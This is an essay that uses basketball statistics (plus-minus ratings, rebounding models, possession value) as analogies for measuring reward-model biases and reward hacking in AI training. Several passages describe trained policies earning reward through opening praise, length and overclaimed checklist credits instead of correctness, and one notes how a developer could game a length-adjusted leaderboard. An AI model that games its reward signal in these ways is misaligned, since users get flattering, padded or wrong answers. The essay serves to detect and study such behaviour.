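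The adjustment can also be exploited. A developer could shorten a chatbot's answers only on the instructions it handles badly. Its losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ so that the chatbot's own term would absorb most of these losses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that some manipulation was still possible, since changing the requested length moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

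The human ranking in that comparison came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. In August 2024 its operators published a version that adjusts for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

The β terms are the chatbots' strengths, each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on the vote. The features were length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For length, the difference is (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B) before a further rescaling, where L_A and L_B are the answers' lengths in tokens. Twenty extra tokens give 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 520 and 500.

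Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Later rankings control for more features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by the site after it was renamed LMArena, adds emoji count and a five-level measure of how positive an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. According to the *Product Changelog* of the original site, now called Arena, it launched a ranking in July 2026 that uses reward models built from millions of its users' preferences. Those reward models may also have learned the users' taste in style.

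### Treating response features as players

An evaluator can apply the method to a reward model by comparing two responses, A and B, to the same prompt:

r_A − r_B = β₁(x_A1 − x_B1) + β₂(x_A2 − x_B2) + … + error

Here r is the reward and each x is a response feature. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as opening praise, the difference is 1 if only A has it, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise, much like the coding for home and away players. Any amount the reward model adds to all responses to the same prompt cancels out.

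The coefficients are easier to interpret than players' ratings. When a team takes Dort off the court, it has to send someone on, so his rating is only meaningful relative to another player's. A response can omit praise without replacing it, and the coefficient for praise estimates the resulting change in reward.

The errors also have different causes. In basketball, much of the error comes from luck, which averages out over more games. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the regression's error comes from features the evaluator left out or from effects that don't add together, and collecting more responses of the same kind won't remove it.

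Collinearity, however, is a problem here just as it is in basketball. If nearly every long answer also opens with praise, the data will support many different ways of dividing credit between length and praise. A basketball analyst has to use the lineups that coaches choose, but the evaluator can deal with the problem more easily because they can ask the policy for long answers without praise and short answers with it. They can also check the coefficients by rewriting individual answers.

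Combinations of features can have effects of their own. For example, praise might raise the reward more when the answer is wrong. Twenty present-or-absent features give 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so the evaluator can't estimate each one separately. Using Petridis and Pelechrinis's approach, the evaluator would start from the sum of the individual effects and depart from it only where there is enough data. The evaluator could then use Grassetti and colleagues' model to check whether the departures are large enough to matter.

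### Dividing the 1.2 gain

Suppose the developer in the invented example has the assistant answer each of 2,000 questions several times before the additional training. A regression on pairs of answers gives coefficients of 1.5 for a correct answer, 1.0 for opening with praise and 0.5 for each extra 100 words. Multiplying each coefficient by the change in its feature gives that feature's share of the gain.

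| Feature | Change during training | Coefficient | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +2 percentage points | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Opening praise | +50 percentage points | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Length | +120 words | 0.5 per 100 words | 0.60 |
| Unexplained | | | 0.07 |
| Total | | | 1.20 |

Correctness accounts for only 2.5% of the gain. Praise accounts for about 42% and length for half. Based on the coefficients, a wrong answer that opens with praise and is 100 words longer gets the same reward as a correct one if nothing else differs.

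Since the coefficients come from the old answers, the calculation also tests how well they predict the new ones, similar to Sill's test on later games. The predicted gain is 1.13, close to the actual 1.2. A much larger gain than predicted would suggest that the policy had found a way to raise its score that wasn't on the list, or that the effects of the listed features had changed. The developer can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the questions, with each question's answers kept together, and repeating the regression, as *Lecture 5* does with stretches of play.

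### Errors the regression can hide

The small unexplained part doesn't prove that the list of features is complete. If an unlisted feature tends to appear with a listed one, the regression adds its effect to the listed feature's coefficient. Suppose a confident tone raises the reward by 1.0, and its share rises by 30 percentage points with every extra 100 words. If length itself adds only 0.2 per 100 words, a regression without confidence on the list would give

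0.2 + 1.0 × 0.30 = 0.5

This is the coefficient in the example, so more than half of the 0.60 credited to length in the table might come from confidence. A developer who responded by limiting answer length could leave most of the bias in place, since the policy could still sound confident in fewer words. Chatbot Arena's first set of style features left out emojis and sentiment, even though its operators were looking specifically for style effects.

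A large penalty creates a different blind spot. Suppose the policy discovers a phrase that adds 3 points of reward, and the phrase appears in only 5 of 10,000 responses. If those responses are otherwise ordinary, a ridge regression with a penalty of 100 estimates its effect as

3 × 5/(5 + 100) ≈ 0.14

The phrase would look harmless, and at that frequency it adds only 0.0015 to the mean reward, but further training could quickly make it common. In basketball, shrinking a rarely used player's rating towards the average makes sense because an extreme record over a few possessions is probably luck. A reward model's scores contain little such luck, so an extreme score in five responses deserves attention.

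The scale of the features also matters. *Lecture 5* warns against standardizing the players' columns (dividing each by its standard deviation), because this shrinks the estimates for regular players too much and those for little-used players too little. An evaluator looking for rare exploits might accept that distortion, even though it would cause more false alarms. A simpler safeguard is to sort the responses by how far their actual reward exceeds the predicted one and read those at the top. The rewards of the five responses with the phrase would exceed their predictions by nearly 3 points. Reading the top responses could also reveal features that nobody had thought to list.

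Even an accurate coefficient for length doesn't show that the extra words are padding. Li and colleagues note that a worked explanation on a reasoning question may make an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length would then remove part of a real improvement. Arena similarly warns about its sentiment adjustment, because good answers may also tend to sound more positive.

The regression shows what raises the score, but the developer needs separate evidence about what makes an answer better. Rosenbaum made this comparison in basketball with a second regression, which related players' APM to their box-score statistics. A box score counts an assist and a defensive rebound as one each, but for a player with average statistics, an extra assist per 40 minutes went with an APM 1.14 points higher, and an extra defensive rebound with an APM only 0.11 points higher.

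## Separating credit taken from value added

An extra defensive rebound may go with such a small rise in APM because the defending team usually gets the ball anyway. A player who takes a rebound that a teammate would have taken raises his own total but not the team's.

Russell Westbrook had this kind of help at Oklahoma City, where in March 2019 he was heading for a third straight season averaging a triple-double. The Ringer (2019) reported that he collected 29.5% of available defensive rebounds with the centre Steven Adams on the court and 24.3% with Adams off it. Adams ranked third in the league in box-outs, in which a player uses his body to keep an opponent away from the ball. Only 16.7% of Westbrook's rebounds were contested, the second-lowest share among players averaging at least four rebounds a game.

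Adams had few defensive rebounds for a centre. The season before, he had averaged more offensive rebounds than defensive ones, which no other player with at least four offensive rebounds a game had ever done. Offensive rebounds are hard to leave for a teammate, so his low defensive totals probably reflect generosity more than a lack of ability.

An evaluator comparing several policies has to separate credit taken from value added, because the policy that collects the most reward may not improve the answers most. The closest sports study to this problem is *A Bayesian two-stage framework for lineup-independent assessment of individual rebounding ability* (Kiriazis, Genest and Leblanc, 2024).

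### Rebounds taken from opponents and from teammates

A player's rebounding rate is the share of missed shots he collects while on the court. Kiriazis and colleagues split it into two factors:

P(player gets the ball) = P(team gets the ball) × P(player gets the ball, given that his team does)

A player's β-ability is how much he raises his team's chance of getting the ball. His γ-ability is how readily he takes a ball that his team already has.

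Suppose opponents miss 100 shots while a player is on the court. His team rebounds 74 of them, including 20 by him, so his rebounding rate is 20%. If he takes five more rebounds from his teammates, his rate rises to 25% and the team still has 74. If he takes the five from opponents instead, his rate also rises to 25%, but the team has 79.

A player who boxes out an opponent so a teammate can get the ball shows high β-ability and low γ-ability. A player who leaves his opponent unguarded to chase the ball may show the reverse, because that opponent then has a better chance of getting it. The team benefits equally whichever of its players gets the ball, so Kiriazis and colleagues consider β-ability more important. They link the model to the common distinction between "winning players" and "stat-padders".

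### Estimating the two abilities

The researchers used records of the 2020–21 season that show, for each missed shot, which ten players were on the court and who got the rebound. They estimated separate offensive and defensive abilities for 366 players with at least 1,000 possessions, and grouped the other 174 players by style of play.

The γ-abilities are easier to estimate because the records identify who took each ball. Once the defending team has the rebound, player i's chance of being the one who collected it is

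e^(γ_i) / (1 + e^(γ_1) + … + e^(γ_5))

The 1 stands for a ball that goes out of bounds, which scorekeepers credit to the team.

The β-abilities are harder because five players share responsibility for each team rebound, as they share a scoring margin in APM. If q is the defending team's chance of getting the ball, the model is

log(q/(1 − q)) = α + (sum of the defenders' β) − (sum of the attackers' β)

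where α is a constant. Adding abilities on this scale builds in diminishing returns, so a strong rebounder improves a weak rebounding lineup more than a strong one.

RAPM's penalty pulls every player's rating towards zero, whereas Kiriazis and colleagues pull each player's β towards his individual rebounding rate, written as a decimal. Andre Drummond had the highest defensive rate in the league, 33.6%, so his β starts at 0.336. Adams's starts at 0.187. The prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the lineup data can still move these values. The model therefore assumes that the box score is roughly right unless the lineup data contradict it. That assumption is reasonable when rebounding rates differ greatly. A player who collects 13.4% of offensive rebounds almost certainly helps his team more than one who collects 0.3%.

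The researchers tested the β model on simulated seasons in which they knew every player's true ability. The estimates followed the true values reasonably well, with a few bad errors. But the researchers had made each player's skill at collecting the ball a fixed multiple of his value to the team, so none of the players was a stat-padder and the test couldn't show whether the model would find one.

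### Drummond, Westbrook and Adams

Kiriazis and colleagues compared the β estimates with individual rebounding rates using Kendall's tau, which is the share of player pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.51 on defence and 0.41 on offence, so the rankings agreed on about 75% of pairs on defence and 70% on offence. Unrelated rankings would agree on half. Since each β starts from the player's individual rate, some of that agreement is built into the model.

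The defensive estimates support the reputations of Drummond, whom critics consider overrated because he collects many uncontested rebounds, and of Adams, whom they consider underrated. Kiriazis (2023), in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, lists the leading players:

| Player | Individual defensive rate | Estimated β | Rank on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andre Drummond | 33.6% | 0.317 | 9th |
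| Steven Adams | 18.7% | 0.302 | 12th |

Drummond's individual rate was almost twice Adams's, but their estimated effects on the team differ by only 0.015. The typical standard deviation of a β estimate is 0.064, so we can't tell from these estimates which of them helped more. Drummond was still among the best defensive rebounders in the league. His individual rate exaggerated his lead over players such as Adams, but much of his rebounding helped his team.

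To find such cases, the researchers ranked players on γ and on β, counting up from the lowest, and subtracted the β rank from the γ rank. They call the difference discordance. A large positive value means that a player collects more than his effect on the team suggests. On defence, Westbrook's discordance was 125.5 and Devin Booker's was 168. The extremes were R.J. Hampton at 279 and Isaac Okoro at −303.

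Kiriazis and colleagues then used the estimates to predict about 25,000 missed shots from the following season, a little over a fifth of the total. They used only shots where all ten players had their own estimates. For about 19,000 of these shots, the five defenders had not appeared together in the earlier data. The predictions were about as good for these new lineups as for familiar ones, so the model had not simply memorized lineups.

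The fit was acceptable but not close. A standard test, which sorts predictions into groups and compares predicted with actual rates, found significant errors with 10 or 11 groups but not with 20. The researchers also didn't compare the model with a simpler one, as Sill did for RAPM, so it isn't clear how much the β estimates improve on individual rates.

Adams and Jonas Valanciunas had nearly identical offensive rebounding rates in 2020–21, and their teams then traded them for each other. The model had rated Valanciunas first in the league on offensive β, at 0.332, and Adams sixth, at 0.231, so it would have predicted that the trade would make Memphis, Adams's new team, worse at offensive rebounding. Kiriazis reports that Memphis instead became much better at it, and that Adams's own rate rose by a quarter. Kiriazis suggests that strong rebounders on Adams's old team had hidden his value.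 The model may have underrated Adams, though a single trade is weak evidence because other players change too.

### Replacing Vanderbilt with Gobert

Kiriazis and colleagues use a possible signing to show how misleading individual rates can be. In their example, Minnesota wants to improve its defensive rebounding by replacing Jarred Vanderbilt, who collects 21.1% of available defensive rebounds, with Rudy Gobert, who collects 28.8%. The difference of 7.7 percentage points would be worth about 3.6 rebounds a game if opponents missed 47 shots, roughly the league average, and if every extra rebound would otherwise have gone to the opponents.

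The β estimates for the other four players in Minnesota's most common lineup add up to 0.531. Vanderbilt's is 0.125 and Gobert's is 0.284. With α at 0.535 and five average attackers at 0.0406 each, the log-odds that Minnesota gets the ball are

with Vanderbilt: 0.535 + 0.531 + 0.125 − 0.203 ≈ 0.99

with Gobert: 0.535 + 0.531 + 0.284 − 0.203 ≈ 1.15

Kiriazis and colleagues convert these to team rebounding rates of 72.8% and 75.9%. The 3.1-point improvement amounts to about 1.5 rebounds a game, less than half the estimate from the individual rates.

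The γ estimates account for the rest. In this lineup, the model predicts that Gobert would collect 25.7% of missed shots, less than his previous rate, because he would share the court with Karl-Anthony Towns, another strong rebounder. Towns's rate would fall from 21.3% to 20.2%. The same formulas give Vanderbilt about 20.1%, so Gobert would collect 5.6 percentage points more than Vanderbilt in the same position. About 3 of those points would come from opponents, and the other 2.6 would be rebounds that Minnesota would have collected anyway.

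The estimate of 3.1 points is uncertain. If Gobert's and Vanderbilt's β estimates have the typical standard deviation and independent errors, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −0.4 to 6 points, which is entirely below 7.7.

Minnesota did acquire Gobert after the 2021–22 season, and his and Towns's individual rates both fell by amounts similar to those predicted. Kiriazis warns that injuries and other trades make a direct comparison difficult.

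### Blocked shots, priors and missing interactions

The model may be wrong about Gobert. When a defender blocks a shot out of bounds, the attacking team keeps the ball and the official record shows an offensive rebound, so a great shot-blocker can appear to lose rebounds. Kiriazis and colleagues note that Gobert and several other leading shot-blockers have surprisingly low β estimates. Leaving out blocked shots would create a different error, because some defenders deliberately tip the ball to a teammate and deserve the credit.

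The prior also partly determines the ranking, because real lineups are not fully mixed. In the extreme case, where two groups of players had only ever faced opponents from their own group, the analyst could raise every β in one group by the same amount without changing any prediction. The prior favours players with high individual rates, so the model will tend to miss mild stat padding. A large discordance on plenty of data is more persuasive because it appears despite the prior.

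The model gives each player the same ability in every lineup, but Kiriazis and colleagues say it is "almost certainly false" that team rebounding depends only on a sum of individual abilities. For example, opponents try to draw Gobert away from the basket by making him guard three-point shooters. Draymond Green probably chases rebounds harder when Kevon Looney, a bigger teammate, is on the bench.

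According to Kiriazis, the model also does not account for whether a game was already decided. This is a serious omission for a study of stat padding, because Lusher and colleagues found that players chased round numbers mostly in one-sided games.

### Credit for work that a response doesn't contain

The product of two probabilities doesn't carry over directly to reward models. A player can collect a rebound only if his team gets the ball, so γ always divides up something the team really has. A reward model can give credit for something that isn't in the response at all. When the reward comes from a checklist, an evaluator can use a sum instead:

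criteria credited = credited and met + credited but not met

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the "not met" part as training proceeds. Every 25 steps, the researchers list the criteria for which the policy has newly gained credit from the training judge. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejects. Counting only new credits separates what training has just taught the policy from mistakes the judge was already making. Yang and colleagues track a similar "overclaim fraction" that isn't limited to new credits.

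With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In about a third of the rejected cases, the criterion required two things and the judge had given credit for a response that contained only one.

These rates are probably too low, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three judges reject it. The panel can also be wrong, but its unanimous rejections matched human experts' judgements about as well as the individual judges did.

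### Ranking three policies

An ordinary reward model gives only a total, so the evaluator can't check individual credits. The evaluator can still compare policies the way Kiriazis and colleagues compared players, replacing γ with each policy's rank on reward gain and β with its rank on outcome gain.

Suppose the developer in the invented example has trained two more versions of the assistant against the same reward model, with different training settings. Policy A is the original version.

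| Policy | Reward gain | Gain in correct answers | Reward rank | Outcome rank | Discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2 points | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| B | 0.8 | 6 points | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0.5 | 5 points | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Policy A ranks highest on reward and lowest on outcome, so if the developer chose by reward, users would get the policy that improved accuracy the least.

Ranks are useful here because reward and accuracy have different units, so subtracting 2 percentage points from 1.2 units of reward would be meaningless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the general point that the gap between a proxy and the true reward changes with the proxy's units and starting point. Doubling every reward would leave the ranks in the table unchanged. But ranking doesn't make scores from two different reward models comparable, so the same reward model has to score all three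 policies.

Three policies provide only weak evidence. If reward and outcome were unrelated, the policy with the highest reward would still come last on outcome one time in three. The outcome measure is also noisy, and a gap as small as the one between B and C could easily reverse with a new set of questions. Kiriazis and colleagues could look for patterns across hundreds of players, but a developer may have only a handful of policies.

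Ranks also hide how large the differences are. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies of three sizes against the weak judge. All three reached similar training rewards, but the panel rated the larger ones higher. Ranking the policies on reward would place them first, second and third on the basis of trivial differences.

The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for all three sizes. Comparing ranks can't reveal a fault that every policy shares to the same degree, just as it couldn't reveal padding if every player in the league padded equally. The developer still needs to compare each policy with the model from before training.

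### Innocent reasons for discordance

Some players collect a lot of rebounds because of their role. Kiriazis and colleagues found that several centres had high discordance on offence, and suggest that centres pick up rebounds simply because they play near the basket. Ball-handlers such as Westbrook tended to have high discordance on defence. Their teams may leave rebounds to them so that they can start a fast attack. In that case Westbrook's rebounds would have had value that β misses, because β only measures which team gets the ball.

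A policy's role can raise its reward in the same way. If the developer trained A mainly to help beginners, its answers might need to be longer and more encouraging, and both qualities raise the reward. Comparing the three policies separately on beginners' questions and on other questions would show whether A's discordance comes from its role.

The outcome measure may also be at fault. A could have become much easier to understand without moving up a ranking based on correct answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when it applied the checklist, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality. An evaluator would have concluded that reward and outcome rose together using the first verdict, but that they diverged using the second.

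In that case, the more detailed ratings support the overall verdict. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. A policy that had lost points only for conciseness would be harder to judge, since some users want a thorough answer.

A low outcome rank can also result from slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how reward errors affect training. Training tends to increase the probability of responses that are already common and score above average, so a policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre ones. If a reward model gives a poor response a mediocre score, it can therefore slow real improvement even when the best response still scores highest. Underrating a mediocre response can help by steering the policy past it towards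 a better one. The proofs use a simplified model with a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues also found that measures of reward model quality based on this theory usually predicted training results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did.

Policy A may therefore be stuck producing mediocre answers, and B may have benefited from a helpful error in the reward model. The developer can test some of these explanations by having experts rank answers from all three policies by usefulness, without knowing which policy wrote them. If the experts also put A last, on both beginners' questions and the rest, neither its role nor a narrow outcome measure is likely to explain the discordance. If they put A first, the count of correct answers probably doesn't reflect an improvement that users would notice, unless praise and length have swayed the experts too.

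## Removing one thing and measuring again

Comparing whole policies can identify one that earned its reward by easy means, but the developer also needs to know which parts of the answers raised the reward. In the regression, praise and length accounted for 1.10 of the 1.2 gain, but the answers differed in many ways at once. A more direct test is to remove one feature from an answer, leave the rest unchanged and score the answer again.

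Basketball analysts would like to do the same with players. They can't replay a game with one player missing, so they look for games and moments that come close to that.

### Games with and without a player

The simplest method, called with-or-without-you, compares a team's results in the games a player played with its results in the games he missed. If a team wins by 4 points on average with its centre and loses by 3 without him, the method values him at 7 points a game. The method assumes the two sets of games are otherwise alike.

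Other conditions are rarely equal when a player is absent. In *Who Fills the Gap?*, Guan and Zhou (2026) studied 2,441 cases from three NBA seasons in which a team ruled out at least one of its three most-used players for medical reasons before a game. On average, three regular players were out in each case, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of losing all three to one player's absence. They also cite research showing that a star's absences depend on the opponent, the point in the season and whether the team played the day before. If a team rests its centre against weak opponents, its good results without him will make him look less valuable than he is.

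The coach also has to give an absent player's minutes to someone else. Guan and Zhou found that teammates with a similar statistical role to the absent players got slightly more time, about 0.63 minutes for each standard deviation of similarity. With-or-without-you therefore measures a player against his replacements, and a star with a good replacement may look less valuable than an equally good star without one. The evidence for this effect is weak, because in Guan and Zhou's data the remaining players' ability to cover the missing roles had no consistent relationship with the final margin.

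An injury is a better basis for comparison than a rest day, because the coach doesn't choose when it happens. *Dancing with the stars* (Chen and Garg, 2018) used injuries to NBA stars as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the team's control that approximates a randomized trial. Teams performed better on average after the star came back than they had before he was hurt. Chen and Garg suggest that a team learns new routines while its star is away and keeps some of them when he returns. If so, an estimate of how good the team is with him depends on whether it uses games from before or after the absence.

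*Captains vs. All-Stars* compares teammates' performance within a single game, before and after a leader leaves suddenly through injury or fouling out. It adjusts for the players on the court, the score and the time remaining. According to Guan and Zhou's summary of this line of research, teammates' plus-minus falls when the departing player is both captain and an All-Star. The opponent and the arena stay the same, which removes two of the problems with comparing separate games. But a player may be more likely to foul out when the other team is attacking him successfully, so these departures aren't entirely random.

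Analysts need such events because ordinary lineups leave many combinations of players untested. *Measuring individual worker output in a complementary team setting* found that the quality of a player's teammates still affected his real plus-minus, a published rating in the same family as RAPM. Leagues don't pair players at random, and by the time a player gets new teammates, he has often aged too.

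### Valuing each moment of a possession

Another approach is to predict what would have happened. Cervone, D'Amour and colleagues (2014), in *A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes*, analysed the same kind of camera data as van Bommel and Bornn and estimated expected possession value (EPV), the number of points the attacking team can expect to score before it loses the ball:

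EPV at time t = E[points scored on the possession | everything recorded up to t]

They illustrate it with a Miami possession against Brooklyn in November 2013.

| Moment | EPV |
|---|---|
| Norris Cole brings the ball up the court | about 1.00 |
| Cole arrives in front of the basket | 1.34 |
| Cole runs past the basket without shooting | 0.77 |
| Cole passes to Rashard Lewis | 1.00 |
| Lewis passes to LeBron James | 1.03 |
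| James gets under the basket | 1.52 |
| James attempts a layup | 1.62 |

The box score gave James two points for his basket but does not record Cole's run, which created a good chance and then wasted it. The model also assigned value to passes that nobody made. Ray Allen, waiting in the corner, was consistently one of the most valuable options, although the model gave him at most a 5% chance of receiving the ball when he was least closely defended.

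Cervone and colleagues calculated EPV by combining a detailed model of how players move with a simpler model of how possessions develop. The simpler model describes a possession by who has the ball, which of seven areas of the court he is in, and whether a defender is within five feet. They estimated the chance of each pass, shot or turnover and averaged the points likely to follow. They assumed that what happens after a completed pass depends on the new situation, not on how the team got there. Planned plays, in which one pass sets up the next, break that assumption.

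Cervone and colleagues measured a player's value by comparing the EPV when he gave up the ball with the EPV a league-average player would have had on receiving it in the same situation. Adding up the changes in EPV while he had the ball wouldn't have worked, because EPV already accounts for who has the ball, so its changes average zero for every player. In 2013–14 Kevin Durant came first at 3.26 points a game, and Rudy Gay came last of 286 players at −2.59. The average player is hypothetical, however, and the model can only roughly estimate how he would do in situations that only a particular kind of player gets into.

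A second measure is more relevant to stat padding. For each shot, the researchers subtracted the value of passing at that moment from the EPV. A player who shoots to raise his own total while a teammate is in a better position would get a negative figure for that shot. Lusher and colleagues had no data on the passes that players could have made when their totals were near a round number, and this measure could provide an estimate. Players' season averages ranged from 0.35 points per shot for Mason Plumlee to −0.05 for Darrell Arthur, and most were positive. A few selfish shots would barely change a season's average, so an analyst looking for padding would calculate a separate average for shots taken by players on 19 or 29 points.

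These are still estimates of passes that never happened. Cervone and colleagues tested their predictions of passes, shots and turnovers on a held-out tenth of the data, but they couldn't test the EPV curve, because a possession happens only once and only its final score is known. The camera data also left out things that affect a shot, such as the position of a player's hands and how high he jumped.

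### Rerunning a fire with one agent's work removed

An AI evaluator can often test what happens when something is removed instead of predicting it. A reward model can score the same answer with and without its first sentence, and a policy can restart from any point in a saved text. To measure what the sentence itself adds to the score, the evaluator should leave the rest of the answer unchanged. If the policy rewrites the rest, the difference in score will also include the sentence's influence on what follows.

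Researchers who train teams of AI agents have used this kind of comparison since the late 1990s to decide how much credit each agent deserves. An agent's difference reward is

D_i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

where G is the team's result. An agent that collects what a teammate would have collected anyway gets nothing, which is how an analyst would like to treat an uncontested rebound.

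*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested the idea on simulated fires. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) try to contain a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and run it again. To calculate an agent's credit, it reruns one step without the water or firebreak that the agent added, keeping everything else the same, and measures how much more burns.

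Moghaddasi trained teams with four kinds of reward and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score is the average time each cell on the map burned, so lower is better.

| Reward given to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The team's result, shared equally | 26.6% |
| A count of the cells the agent treated in or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |
| Difference reward measured by replay | 20.9% |

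The count of treated cells works like a counting statistic, because an agent gets credit for treating a cell even if a teammate has also treated it or the treatment saves nothing. Rewarding agents by this count was still better than sharing the team's result equally, but the difference reward beat both in all eight pairs of training runs.

The replays have to use the same random events. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread differently in the two versions, the variance of the credit was 934 times as large, and 47% of the credits were negative even though treating a cell can't make a fire worse. A basketball analyst comparing games with and without a player faces the same kind of noise, because luck differs between games.

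Moghaddasi also used the benchmark to test the credit estimated by critics, the neural networks in the third row of the table. Critics learn to predict the team's result and derive each agent's credit from those predictions. The four critics tested explained more than 90% of the variation in results, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit measured by replay. They even gave credit at moments when all 20 of an agent's possible actions had led to the same result in every replay.

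The regression in the invented example gives an accurate total, but that doesn't prove it divides the total correctly between praise and length.

Replay has limits too. Rerunning a single step gives no credit for a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later. Moghaddasi also replayed actions to the end of the fire, but the results were so noisy that, for the one critic tested with 256 replays of each action, even that many were too few to rank an agent's actions. A reward model scores a finished answer immediately, so an evaluator who edits the text and scores it again avoids both problems.

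*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction to train pairs of language models, in which one model reasons about a mathematics problem and the other gives the answer. The first model's credit is the reward for their joint answer minus the reward when the second model answers alone. On a standard set of problems, this method beat a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points with all four base models in the main comparison, though results on other tests were mixed. The second model's credit can't be calculated the same way, because without that model there is no answer to score. An evaluator has a similar problem when testing how correctness affects a reward model's score. The evaluator can delete praise from a response and score it again, but has to replace a correct fact with a wrong one.

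The choice of replacement affects the result. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) discusses three replacements for an agent's action: a random action, the action of a fixed reference policy, or whatever the same policy would typically do. If an evaluator replaces a compliment with what the assistant typically writes after training, the replacement will often be another compliment, so the measured effect will be small. The assistant from before training is a better reference for the developer, who wants to know what training changed.

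### When two items do the same job

Removing one thing at a time can miss an effect completely. In the wildfire simulator, if two crews put water on the same burning cell, removing either crew's water changes nothing. Both crews get zero credit, although the cell would have kept burning if neither had acted.

Suppose a reward model adds a flat 1.0 to the score of any answer that contains one or more compliments. If an answer has one compliment at the beginning and another at the end, deleting either one alone leaves the score unchanged. An evaluator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that compliments don't affect the score.

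The Shapley value, a method from the game theory of the 1950s, solves this by considering every order in which the items could be added. An item's value is its average contribution over all the orders:

φ_i = average of [v(earlier items and i) − v(earlier items)]

where v is the score with only those items present. With two compliments, there are two orders.

| Order | Credit to the opening compliment | Credit to the closing compliment |
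|---|---|---|
| Opening first | 1.0 | 0 |
| Closing first | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The credits now add up to the 1.0 that the compliments earn together. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the method's properties. The method also gives equal credit to two items that always contribute equally, and no credit to an item that never changes the score.

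Removing items one at a time can also give them too much credit. If a compliment adds 1.0 to the reward only when the answer also agrees with the user, deleting either the compliment or the agreement lowers the reward by 1.0. The two drops sum to 2.0, although the compliment and agreement together add only 1.0. The Shapley value again gives 0.5 to each.

Although a Shapley value is useful for dividing a total, it doesn't predict the effect of a particular edit. A developer who deletes only the opening compliment in the first example will see no change in reward, even though the compliment's Shapley value is 0.5. To find out whether one repair will be enough, the developer should test that repair.

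This method also takes a lot of work, because ten features can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, which involve 1,024 different versions of the response. Li, Kuang and colleagues make it practical for larger teams by estimating the average from a random sample of combinations. For text, every version also needs careful editing, so it makes sense to group features that probably overlap, such as several kinds of flattery, and divide credit only within each group.

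### Rewriting a response twice

It is hard to remove one feature from text without changing others. An evaluator can ask a language model to rewrite thousands of responses without praise, but the model may also correct spelling, tidy the formatting or change the tone. The change in reward will then include the effects of these other edits.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, devised a way to remove them, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They define the effect of a feature as the average difference in reward between two versions of a response that differ in nothing else:

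effect = E[R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without it)]

To measure a feature's effect on reward, Reber and colleagues rewrite each response twice, first to remove the feature and then to put it back, and compare the rewards of the two rewritten versions. Comparing the average rewards of responses with and without the feature is simpler, but it fails if the two groups differ in other ways. Comparing each response with a single rewrite avoids most of those differences, but the result also reflects other changes the rewriter made.

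They tested the method on film reviews, asking whether a reward model cared if a review began with a vowel. It should make almost no difference. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel, knowing that GPT-4o, the model doing the rewriting, would correct the errors without being asked. One review gave these scores:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
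|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The correct effect is zero, and comparing the two rewrites shows this because GPT-4o had corrected the errors in both.

The algebra is short. Let τ be the true effect of the feature and s the average change in reward from the rewriter's side effects. For responses that start with the feature,

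original − rewrite = τ − s

rewrite of the rewrite − rewrite = (τ + s) − s = τ

When a response starts without the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. Averaging over the responses that started with the feature estimates its effect where it already occurs, and averaging over those that started without it estimates the effect it would have if added. The two estimates can differ, and an overall estimate weights them by the size of each group.

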